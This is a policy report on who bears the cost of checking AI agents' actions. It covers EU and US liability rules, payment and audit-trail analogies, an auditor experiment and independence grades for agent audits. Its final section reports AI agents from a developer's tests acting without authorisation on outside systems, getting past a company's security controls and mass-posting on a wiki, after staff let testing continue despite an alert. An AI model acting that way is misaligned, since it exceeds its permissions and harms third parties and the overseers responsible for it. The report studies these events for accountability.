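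The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough, and that a third set of rules would add uncertainty. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, opposed the withdrawal. Supporters of the directive warned that victims would face different national rules and that losses outside product liability, such as those from discrimination, would go uncompensated. The Commission had forecast in 2022 that clearer liability would add 500 million to 1.1 billion euros to the value of the AI market by 2025, assuming that legal certainty would encourage companies to adopt AI.

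The argument about national differences seems weaker than the one about uncovered losses, because the withdrawn directive would have let each country keep its own definition of carelessness. The withdrawal matters most for financial losses and for claims against deployers, which the Product Liability Directive mostly leaves to national law. In a 2025 study for the European Parliament, Andrea Bertolini preferred strict liability for high-risk AI.

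### The AI AGENT Act in the United States

The Congressional Research Service found in July 2026 that no federal guidance specifically addressed agentic AI, according to Forkast. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would change that for agents that serve consumers. It would give trusted agents access to large online platforms and require those agents to act in their users' interests (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). A firm's internal payment agent would probably fall outside the bill.

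Warner released a discussion draft in June and introduced the bill in July. According to a summary by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026), the draft requires real-time records of everything an agent does for its user. The provider must give the user those records unless the user has previously told the agent to delete them. The provider therefore pays for the recording.

That arrangement protects privacy and works for disputes between the user and the provider, but it does little for anyone else. If a consumer's agent orders 40 chairs instead of 4, the duty in the summary gives the shop no right to the record, and the user may already have had it deleted. The duty also doesn't require a record that a shop, bank or court could verify without trusting the provider.

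The bill approaches verification through technical standards instead. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify open protocols, or develop standards where none exist, for limited and revocable permissions and for auditable verification of an agent's identity and actions. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the protocols would cover creating auditable records. Setting standards first is defensible, since a statute that prescribed one logging technique now could lock in a poor design. But until companies adopt the standards, a user might receive only the provider's unsupported account of what an agent did.

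CyberScoop reports that the draft would also require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity. This would have helped in cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where the company could not tell whose agent was attacking it. However, a link in a registry is useful only if the agent identifies itself to the websites it visits.

Under the bill, independent bodies approved by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would certify providers. Certification would create a rebuttable presumption that the provider complies with the law. This presumption favours the company, unlike the European ones, which favour the injured person. It gives providers a reason to pay for certification, but it could make a careless certified provider harder to hold liable. Davis Wright Tremaine lists liability for an agent's unauthorised or mistaken actions among the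 bill's open questions.

Congress has not enacted the bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which its supporters would have to introduce it again.

### The FTC's position on responsibility

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson took the same position at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan quotes Ferguson's comparison of agents to tools: if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". According to Hennis, he was referring to cases where companies had described systems as beyond human control, but later reviews of the records showed that the systems had followed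 instructions.

Zweifel-Keegan infers a de facto federal standard under which companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied. A chair's remarks at a conference do not create a duty to keep logs, and Ferguson opposed new legislation for now. Keeping such logs may still be a good idea for a company that expects an investigation.

Ferguson expressed this view of developers earlier, in a 2024 dissent that objected to penalising Rytr for making an AI writing tool that customers could use to write fake reviews. Read together, the dissent and the remarks place responsibility on whoever gives the instruction. That principle works well when an agent does as it is told, but it doesn't settle the invoice case, because the firm told the agent to pay its supplier and the agent paid someone else.

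Existing law may also be a poor fit for agents that break into computers. Law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that the hacking statutes are not well equipped to extend liability to the people behind such agents, partly because the main federal statute requires a person to act intentionally. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. If Ohm and Rossini are right, a victim could have no one to sue even when an audit trail shows exactly what the agent did.

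### Guidance and recommendations elsewhere

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It treats organisations as remaining accountable for what their agents do. It advises them to limit each agent's access to tools and data, decide which actions need a person's approval, and monitor agents after deployment. It also suggests that deployers agree on responsibilities with their developers and suppliers, including through contracts.

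The framework puts most of the cost of checking on the deployer, which also controls the agent's permissions. This makes sense for the invoice firm, which could have required approval for new accounts. But the framework creates no presumption in the supplier's favour and gives it no right to see the logs. A court might treat the framework's advice as evidence of what a careful company does, but that would only help a claimant who could find out whether the firm had followed it.

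Australia's parliamentary committee on AI tabled its final report on 24 November 2026, with more than 40 recommendations according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Recommendation 22, as Neely (2026) summarises it in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, is that the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent carries out a task for which they would otherwise be responsible. A developer and a deployer could each argue that the other is the responsible party.

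Neely concludes that the quality of the records becomes the deployer's own problem. In a ServiceNow demonstration he cites, an agent with permission to refund less than 25 dollars completed an 18-dollar refund, but a control outside the model stopped a 40-dollar one. The record showed both the limit and the refused attempt. Neely would require such records for an agent that spends money, commits the business or advises a customer, but not for one that only drafts summaries or books meetings. This would cover the invoice agent, which the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not.

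Contracts can undo a careful division of responsibility. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, criticises powerful developers' freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to identify risks. The EU's Product Liability Directive limits this by barring manufacturers from using contracts to escape liability to injured people.

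### Official estimates of compliance costs

The European Commission's main cost estimates for the AI Act date from its 2021 impact assessment. For a high-risk system worth about 170,000 euros, the Commission expected the developer to spend 6,000 to 7,000 euros on meeting the requirements and another 3,000 to 7,500 on verifying compliance. It expected the deployer to spend 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year on human oversight.

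A supporting study by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated the cost at about 29,300 euros for a system of the same value, including 4,390 euros for documentation and record-keeping. The total is much higher partly because it assumes a company that does none of the required work already. Spread over the invoice agent's 200,000 steps, 4,390 euros is about 2.2 cents a step, but that includes paperwork unrelated to logs.

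These estimates predate today's agents, and Regulation 2026/1744 describes the burden as heavier than expected, which it attributes to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The figures also leave out the costs of a dispute, such as searching logs for a court or hiring an expert to rebut a presumption. They do suggest that a deployer could spend more each year on human oversight than the developer spends in total on records.

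### Who pays and who benefits

The table includes proposals and voluntary guidance because there is still little binding law on agents. It shows what legislators and officials chose, but not whether those choices work. The EU's logging duties do not yet apply to anyone, and the rules now in force would help the supplier with the missing 9,000 euros very little.

| Rule and status | Duty | Who pays | Who benefits |
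|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Build automatic logging into high-risk systems | Developer | Regulators and deployers |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) (same dates) | Keep logs for at least six months | Whichever company controls them | Regulators, and claimants who can obtain them |
| Product Liability Directive, Article 9 (national law due 9 December 2026) | Disclose evidence after a plausible claim | Mainly the developer | Injured individuals |
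| Product Liability Directive, Article 10 (same date) | Rebut a presumed defect or causal link | Developer | Injured individuals |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Disclose evidence on high-risk systems and rebut a presumed causal link | Developer or deployer | People and companies harmed by carelessness |
| AI AGENT Act (not enacted) | Keep real-time records | Provider of the agent | The agent's user |
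| FTC chair's remarks (not a rule) | Answer for the instructions given to an agent | Whoever gave them | Consumers |
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Limit, approve and monitor agents' actions | Mainly the deployer | The deployer and the people it deals with |
| Australia's Recommendation 22 (not law) | Answer for tasks handed to an agent | The person or company otherwise responsible | Affected parties |

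## Lessons from payments, securities markets and pollution audits

Payments, securities markets and pollution audits offer some evidence of what happens when the cost of verification moves from one party to another. Some countries make banks prove that a customer authorised a disputed payment. US regulators made exchanges and brokers share the cost of a central record of share trading. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories, then measured the pollution.

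### Banks that have to prove authorisation

If a consumer in the United States denies making a 300-dollar transfer from their account and the dispute reaches court, the bank has to prove that the consumer authorised it. If the bank can't, the U.S. Code's *Consumer liability* normally limits the consumer's loss to 50 dollars. The limit can rise to 500 dollars for someone who takes more than two business days to report a lost card. A consumer who ignores a suspicious entry on a statement for more than 60 days can lose more, but only if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented the later losses.

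Under the U.S. Code, the documents that a bank must give its customer about a transfer are initial proof that the money went to someone else, but they do not prove that the customer agreed to it.

Article 72 of the European Union's second Payment Services Directive has a similar rule. When a customer denies having authorised a payment, the provider must prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical breakdown. The provider's record that someone used the card or credential is "not necessarily" enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent, though a judge can still find it convincing in a particular case.

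*Chip and PIN is Broken* (2010), by Steven Murdoch and colleagues at Cambridge, shows why that caution makes sense. A small device they put between a card and a shop's terminal made the terminal accept any PIN. The receipt then recorded that the customer had entered the correct one. A bank could store that record perfectly and still be wrong about what the customer did.

The directive also covers payments ordered through a payment initiation service, a company that instructs a customer's bank on the customer's behalf, much as an agent might. If the customer denies authorising the payment, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day, before the two companies settle who is liable. The initiation service then has to prove that its own part worked properly, and must compensate the bank if it was at fault.

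This arrangement would suit AI agents well, because the injured person wouldn't have to find out which company made the mistake. But it works only if both companies are licensed and easy to identify, and if the bank can afford the refund. An agent's deployer and developer may meet neither condition.

A new EU regulation is due to replace these rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*, negotiators reached a provisional agreement in November 2025 and expected formal adoption in 2026. The law firm Freshfields reports that the regulation keeps the duty to refund but lets a provider wait up to 15 business days if it has objective reasons to suspect the customer of fraud.

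These rules would do little for the firm whose agent sent 9,000 euros to the wrong account. The US rule covers only consumers' accounts, and the EU directive lets banks and business customers agree to drop Article 72. The firm's bank also sent the money to the account number the agent gave it, and European law generally treats such a transfer as correctly executed.

A newer European rule would help more. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check, free of charge, that the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer and warn the payer if it doesn't. The warning would probably have exposed the mistake in the invoice case if the firm had set its agent to stop and ask a person. But a business that sends payments in batches can opt out of the check, and the warning is useless if an agent clicks through it.

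### Cash machine disputes in the United States and Britain

In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, compared who bore the burden of proof in the United States and Britain when bank customers disputed cash withdrawals. American banks had to refund the money unless they could prove that the customer was at fault. British banks usually insisted that their systems could not be wrong, and customers had no way to show otherwise.

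John Munden, a British policeman, complained about six withdrawals totalling 460 pounds and was convicted of attempted fraud. He won his appeal after the bank refused to let the defence's expert examine its systems. Like the subpostmasters in the Horizon cases, he had faced an accusation based on records that only the other side could test.

Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) concludes that the American rule gave banks a reason to protect their systems properly. Banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands grew careless and later suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had less fraud because they spent the money more effectively. Anderson's earlier paper cites an estimate that customers' false claims under the rule cost the average US bank about 15,000 dollars a year, which seems small beside the benefits.

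This comparison agrees with what Guerra and colleagues' model predicts when victims can't prove carelessness. But it covers only a few countries, which also differed in their banking systems and their criminals, and it relies heavily on individual cases and industry contacts. Banks that denied fraud would also have recorded less of it, so the true difference may have been larger than it looked.

Like those banks, deployers choose the safeguards and hold the records. But a bank can learn from the pattern across thousands of disputes, while the invoice firm has perhaps one a year, which is too few to learn from in this way. The firm's developer or insurer sees many more cases, so putting the burden on the deployer will improve safeguards more if the deployer passes on what it learns to them.

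### Card fraud after the 2015 liability shift

On 1 October 2015, the main US card networks changed who paid when a criminal used a counterfeit card in a shop. Until then, the bank that had issued the card usually bore the loss. After that, it fell on whichever side had not adopted chip cards. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could only read the magnetic stripe, the shop's side paid. If both had upgraded, the loss stayed with the bank.

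The rule was easy to apply because the transaction data showed whether the shop had used a chip reader. Nobody had to find out how the criminal had copied the card or whether the shop had been careless.

Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded was 76% lower in December 2018 than in September 2015. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) shows a less favorable trend for card fraud as a whole.

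| Type of card fraud | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 3.68 billion dollars | 2.91 billion dollars | −21% |
| Remote, such as online | 3.40 billion dollars | 4.57 billion dollars | +34% |
| Total | 7.08 billion dollars | 7.48 billion dollars | +6% |

Some criminals probably moved online when shops became harder to cheat. But online fraud also rose because online shopping was growing and large data breaches had put many card numbers into circulation. The fall in shop fraud is also hard to attribute to the rule change. Chips make cards difficult to copy whoever pays for fraud, and banks were already issuing chip cards. Shops that upgraded early may have differed from those that waited. No comparable group of shops stayed under the old rule throughout, although petrol stations had until 2021 to upgrade their pumps.

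The data suggest that a liability rule tied to one visible precaution can get companies to adopt that precaution, but losses may then move to wherever it doesn't apply. A card network could apply a similar rule to agents by putting the loss on a merchant that failed to check an agent's signed permission, or on an agent provider that didn't supply one. The network should then expect more losses from whatever the permission doesn't cover.

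### What a signed mandate can prove

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one attempt to record permission in a form that other companies can check. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes two of its records. An intent mandate sets out the limits the user has approved, such as the kind of product and the highest price. A cart mandate ties the approval to a particular basket of goods. Both are digitally signed, so a merchant can detect later changes to the terms.

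This makes some disputes easy to resolve. If the user signed a limit of 30 dollars and the agent paid 60, the mandate and the payment record show that the agent overspent. The mandate also helps against prompt injection, an attack in which hidden text on a web page gives the agent new instructions. The attacker can change what the agent tries to do, but can't produce the user's signature on the new terms.

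Disputes about what the user meant are harder. Luitel gives an example in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). Someone asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop's record shows an order from the customer's account, the agent provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment company's record shows the charge. All three records can be accurate and still not link the charge to the instruction.

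Permission to enter an account often lasts much longer than a task. A user may have connected an agent to a shop weeks earlier, and the shop sees only that the connection still works. Luitel proposes giving each task a random reference that appears in the records of every company involved. The agent provider would sign a statement linking that reference to the user, the agent and the limits on the task, and the shop would check the limits before accepting the order. An agent that passed the task to another agent would have to pass on the same reference and could not widen the limits.

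Even this would not ensure that the rule the software derives matches the user's request. If the provider turned "find me a shirt" into permission to buy one, a valid signature would cover the wrong rule. Luitel proposes that the user approve the structured version before the agent starts, and that the provider keep the original request so that investigators can compare the two. Asking for approval works for an occasional large purchase, but someone who has to approve a page of conditions for every small errand will soon stop reading them.

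AP2 also doesn't settle how long each company has to keep its records, how anyone can retrieve them or who bears the loss. The AI AGENT Act would require some records from the user's side, but Luitel notes that it wouldn't require a connected chain of evidence across all the companies involved. NIST, the US standards institute, also proposed starting its standards work with the easier case of agents inside a single organisation, where one party controls most of the systems.

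A mandate could have named the supplier's account, so that a payment to any other account would fail verification. But the invoice firm would have had to supply the right account number in advance, which would have required the check against the supplier list that it skipped.

### Who bears a disputed agent purchase

The rule that US banks must prove authorisation may not protect someone whose agent buys the wrong thing, because of how an unauthorised transfer is defined. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Consumer's Liability for Unauthorized Transfers*, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave someone the means of access and the authority to make transfers, and hadn't told the bank that this authority had ended.

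FBT Gibbons considers a consumer who sends an agent to buy a replacement filter. The agent buys the wrong one at double the price. Because the consumer gave the agent access and a general task, the purchase may be legally authorised. The bank would then meet its burden of proof by showing that the consumer authorised the agent, which the consumer never disputed. A court could take a narrower view of the agent's authority, and no US regulator has settled the question.

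Card networks have started to write their own rules for agent payments. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework to 18 April 2026. According to FBT Gibbons, the framework requires identity checks and a special payment token, while Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents at that point. The TinyFish newsletter article *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* reports that Visa's rules require cardholders to define the payment instructions and order confirmations to be kept for 120 days. It adds that the dispute process doesn't yet collect evidence of how an agent interpreted its instructions. Another article in the newsletter, *The Dispute File Is the Spec*, finds no dispute category for agents in Visa's public list, so a cardholder would have to file the case as ordinary online fraud.

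The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has committed to covering mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network.

| How the agent pays | Likely position after a mistaken purchase |
|---|---|
| US debit card or bank transfer | The consumer may bear the loss if giving the agent access counts as authorisation |
| Visa card | The cardholder would have to dispute the purchase as ordinary online fraud |
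| Mastercard | Ordinary dispute rules, which nobody wrote with agents in mind |
| American Express, registered agent | American Express, under its own commitment |
| Stablecoin through the x402 protocol | The consumer, who has no right to reverse the payment |

The last row covers digital currency pegged to an ordinary currency. A developer could choose this method because it is fast and cheap, and the user might never know that they had lost the right to dispute a payment as a result. Network rules can't override the protection that federal law gives consumers, but many disputes are settled under those rules and never reach a court.

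Shoppers also have different grounds for disputing credit and debit card charges, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), which reports on a banking conference. A New York enforcement attorney argued there that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That seems a sensible default when the provider holds the only record of the instructions, but it would be a poor one when the user wrote vague instructions and the agent made a reasonable guess. A signed mandate would help distinguish these cases.

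### Paying for the Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, partly because the records were scattered among exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, to plan a single system that would track every order in shares and options. Brokers began reporting to this system, the Consolidated Audit Trail, in 2020.

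Each company reports only its own part in handling an order, and the system links the reports. If one broker reports sending an order to another and the second reports nothing, the mismatch appears in the linked record and somebody has to correct it. The record therefore doesn't depend on one company's honesty. Agents at different companies that hand work to one another need the same kind of matching.

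When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it estimated that the central system would cost between $36.5 million and $55 million a year to run, but the annual cost later rose to between roughly $200 million and $250 million. The system takes in hundreds of billions of records a day, so each record still costs less than a thousandth of a cent.

The SEC's 2016 analysis put the industry's total yearly spending on this kind of reporting at about 1.7 billion dollars, more than thirty times the expected cost of running the central system. Most of that spending was inside brokers, although much of it replaced older reporting systems. Storing agents' logs could also be a small part of the cost of making them usable.

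The exchanges and FINRA paid for the central system at first, while the industry argued about fees. In September 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the fee for each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and the exchange or FINRA. But the exchanges and FINRA could recover their share by charging brokers more. On a trade with a 3-cent fee, each party would formally owe 1 cent, but the brokers could end up paying all 3.

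The American Securities Association, a trade group, and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the order. In July 2025 the federal appeals court in Atlanta set it aside for two reasons. The SEC had not properly considered the effects of letting the exchanges pass on their whole share, a departure from its earlier position that both sides should contribute. It had also relied on its economic analysis from 2016, although costs had since risen severalfold. The court sent the matter back to the SEC without deciding who should pay, and delayed the effect of its ruling for 60 days.

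Since then the dispute has widened to include the system's total cost as well as how to divide it. The SEC has relaxed some of the system's requirements to save money, and its chair, Paul Atkins, has put the scope and funding of the whole system under review. In February 2025, before the ruling, the SEC had already stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of individual investors. Critics had considered collecting this information a serious privacy risk.

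The exchanges and FINRA also control the committee that sets the system's budget, while brokers only advise it. A party that can pass on its whole share of the cost has little reason to keep the total down. Developers could be in a similar position if they designed the logs for agents while deployers paid to fill and store them. If developers had to bear a share of that cost and couldn't pass it on as a separate fee, they would have some reason to consider whether each field is worth having.

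This system is a poor model for a central archive of everything agents do. Securities regulators deal with a known list of licensed companies, which report similar events and lose their licences if they refuse. Agents' tasks range from booking flights to editing medical records, and many deployers have no comparable regulator. Also, only regulators can search the audit trail, so an investor with a complaint can't look up their own order. A supplier trying to find its 9,000 euros would have the same problem if only regulators could search the agent archive.

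### The Gujarat experiment

The deployer could instead hire an outside auditor to examine its agent. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this concern in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat requires factories with a high potential for pollution to get a private audit every year. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. The rules already included common safeguards, such as limits on how many factories an auditor could take on and how many years it could audit the same one.

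The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 factories for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The experiment ran for two years from 2009 and changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
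- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of factories and measured the same pollutants again, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, they reported that 7% of factories were over the limit, while the back-checks found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

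Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported much more honestly at the factories that didn't choose or pay them. The improvement therefore can't come only from better auditors ending up in the new system.

Factories in the new system also cut their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

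The experiment is far stronger evidence than the payment data because it assigned factories to the new system at random. It is also direct evidence against the usual arrangement, at least where audits are cheap and clients can easily switch auditors. But it can't show which of the changes had the largest effect. Without back-checks, randomly assigned auditors might have had no reason to lie but also no reason to work hard. The experiment also didn't test who should pay into the central pool if such a system became permanent.

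Back-checks need not be expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit of an agent costs 1,000 euros and a central body repeats one audit in ten. The repeats add 100 euros to the average cost of an audit. If an auditor would gain 500 euros in future business by hiding a fault, it has a financial reason to be honest only if getting caught would cost it more than 5,000 euros. Losing the right to do such audits would probably be enough.

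The method transfers best to actions that leave a second record. A back-checker can compare a payment agent's audited results with the bank statement months later. An agent's judgement is harder to re-measure than the smoke from a chimney, because the same model may answer differently the next time or the developer may have replaced it. The back-checker would need the sealed records of the original run or a test environment that still contained the old version. Pollution auditors can also measure against a numerical limit, while an agent's auditor first needs a precise claim to test, of the kind Zhao and colleagues describe.

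### Grading the independence of agent audits

AI adds a new way for an auditor to be too close to its client, because the auditor may use an AI that shares the audited agent's weaknesses. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of independence covers only the auditor's relationship with the company. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading three aspects of independence separately, from 0 to 3.

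| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditing AI shares with the agent | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same company | Different version of the model, but shared tools or hosting | Logs that the agent can't edit but its provider can |
| 2 | An outside firm that the deployer pays | Model and tools from a different vendor | Signed logs with an outside witness |
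| 3 | An auditor that a regulator or insurer appoints and pays | No shared AI model, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from protected hardware |

The auditor assigns the first grade using a chart of who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each party. Others can check the chart against contracts and payment records. If a company won't disclose which model it uses, the second grade can't exceed 1. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a regulator's own auditor would still get a 0 if it relied on the agent's account of itself. A named person, never an AI, has to sign the opinion.

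The concern about shared models has a simple mathematical basis. If several AI auditors tend to miss the same faults, adding more of them brings little new information. For *n* auditors whose misses have a correlation of ρ, the number of truly independent opinions is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, three auditors are worth 1.5 independent ones, and adding more can never make them worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes. Buying the second opinion from another vendor therefore helps less than one might expect. In the invoice case, a plain program that compares the account number with the supplier list would be better than a second model from either vendor, because it has no model that could misread the invoice in the same way.

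They illustrate the grades with an agent that checks invoices and purchase orders. In one setup, the company's internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. The example assumes that 90% of the first agent's misses have causes that also affect the second, so the second catches only about 10% of them. It also assumes that the team reports 60% of what it catches, so the audit reveals about 6% of the faults the first agent missed. The audit finds none of the cases in which an operator rewrote the log.

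In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an outside auditor paid by the company exposes at least 77% of each type of fault when it uses a different vendor's AI model, fixed checks and protected records. If a regulator appoints the auditor instead, that minimum rises to 86%. They conclude that improving the evidence should come first, using different AI models second and changing who appoints the auditor last. They stress that they chose the inputs themselves and that the percentages are not estimates for any real system. The model also omits false alarms, which somebody has to pay to investigate.

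The Gujarat results cast doubt on that order of priorities. The model assumes that a client-paid outside auditor reports 90% of the faults it catches. In Gujarat, auditors reported 7% of factories as over the particulate limit when 59% were, so they reported at most about 12% of the violations. At that rate, the client-paid audit would reveal only about 10% of the hardest faults, and letting a regulator appoint the auditor would raise that share by about 76 percentage points instead of 9.

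The 12% comes from one pollutant in one Indian state, and it may include violations that auditors did not measure as well as those they hid. Firms that audit AI agents may have more reputation to lose than the Gujarat auditors did. But the calculation shows that the ranking depends heavily on how honest client-paid auditors are assumed to be, and in the best experiment on the subject they were much less honest than in the model.

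Hardly any auditors of agents would earn the top grade for who controls them. An insurer could appoint some without a new law by requiring deployers to be audited as a condition of cover. Unlike the Gujarat factories, the insurer would lose money if an auditor hid a serious fault. But an insurer competing for a large client might still choose a lenient auditor, so someone would also have to repeat a sample of its audits.

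## Who pays for checking now

Hardly any AI agents have an independent auditor yet. The companies that run agents do some of the checking and the people who deal with the results do much of the rest, but few of them publish what it costs. The best-documented costs are those of a company that had to search its own records after its agents caused trouble elsewhere.

### OpenAI's review of its own agents

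In 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing new models, its agents acted without authorisation on other organisations' websites and computer systems, most seriously those of Hugging Face. OpenAI has since been working back through its records month by month to find other cases. According to OpenAI's 30 September update, quoted in Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, about 7,000 processors are searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records "at a cost of over half a million dollars a day". By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations.

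OpenAI notifies an organisation if an agent got past the organisation's security controls or disrupted its service, and also in doubtful cases. A notification does not mean that an agent compromised a system or saw private data, so the count of 100 is a poor measure of harm. It does show how many outside organisations had some reason to check their own systems.

Software does most of the reading. After a broad search, three rounds of AI review narrow the results, and human investigators look at each remaining case. The quoted cost works out to about 3 dollars per processor per hour, so it probably covers computing but not wages. A month at that rate costs about 15 million dollars, and OpenAI expects the review to take months.

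By early August, OpenAI had already used 3 million hours of processor time to scan more than 7 billion logs. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) cites experts who valued that time at 4 to 15 million dollars, and considers 7 million a safe guess. That is about a tenth of a cent per log. At the same price, an AI could read all 200,000 steps that the invoice agent takes in a year for about 200 dollars. The comparison is loose, since a log may be much longer or shorter than a step. But it suggests that a small firm could afford to have software read its agent's records, and that the expensive part would be paying someone to follow up on what the software finds.

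Searching the records also seems to cost far more than storing them. At a typical cloud price of about 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing 50 petabytes would cost $1 million a month, compared with the $15 million that OpenAI spends on searching them.

The true cost to OpenAI could be higher or lower. Forlini points out that the company may have moved computing power from research instead of buying more. It would still have lost whatever that research was worth, and one of its engineers told a security conference that it was deliberately slowing research to improve security. Wages add to the cost. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that roughly 100 people helped work out what happened at Hugging Face. If each had spent two weeks on it at 5,000 dollars a week (both figures invented), their wages would add 1 million dollars.

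OpenAI has unusually strong reasons to pay for checking. Forlini mentions its possible legal liability and its plans to sell shares to the public. A firm with neither concern might never check its agents. Even large developers seem to have checked late. Seetharaman and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google and Meta found similar behaviour by their own agents after the Hugging Face incident prompted them to search. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that constant monitoring of agents' logs sounded like a basic precaution.

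Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI had already paid for the records and the alarm, but its staff misjudged what the alarm meant, and storing more records would not have corrected that.

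OpenAI both developed and deployed these agents, and it held the logs itself, so the case provides little evidence about how two companies would split the cost of checking.

### What the affected parties and outsiders spent

Hugging Face began paying to investigate the agent's activity before it knew whose agent it was. OpenAI acknowledges that Hugging Face had started to reconstruct the activity with its own open-source models before the two companies' teams made contact. Hugging Face had also gone to the FBI, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. A company with fewer engineers would have had to hire investigators or leave the activity uninvestigated.

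The agents also left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), a moderator noticed the posts in June and began to delete them. Nobody has published how many hours this took. At ten seconds a post, 17,000 deletions would take 47 hours, although bulk-deletion tools would be much faster.

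Four independent researchers later rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and put them online. The moderator was sensibly clearing up a mess, but deleting the pages also removed evidence from public view. The evidence survived only because the wiki's software keeps old versions, which served as an independent record of what the agents had written.

Other volunteers and researchers did similar work. The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* counts six independent investigations that together identified more than 10 further websites. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to one affected site, a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. The teacher would have to read every edit to know whether any of them changed the chemistry.

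Public bodies have spent money too. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had alerted a sixth Australian government body by early October, and that the government had told its agencies to review their older technology. Some of that review was probably overdue anyway, so it would be wrong to attribute its whole cost to OpenAI's agents.

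### Who learned of it first

The party that noticed the activity first was often not the party that could explain it.

| Where the agents acted | Who noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity | OpenAI's staff traced it to their own tests around 18 July and told Hugging Face on 20 July |
| DSEwiki, from 24 May | A moderator, in June | Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on 21 June, the edits stopped the next day, and the public learned of it in September |
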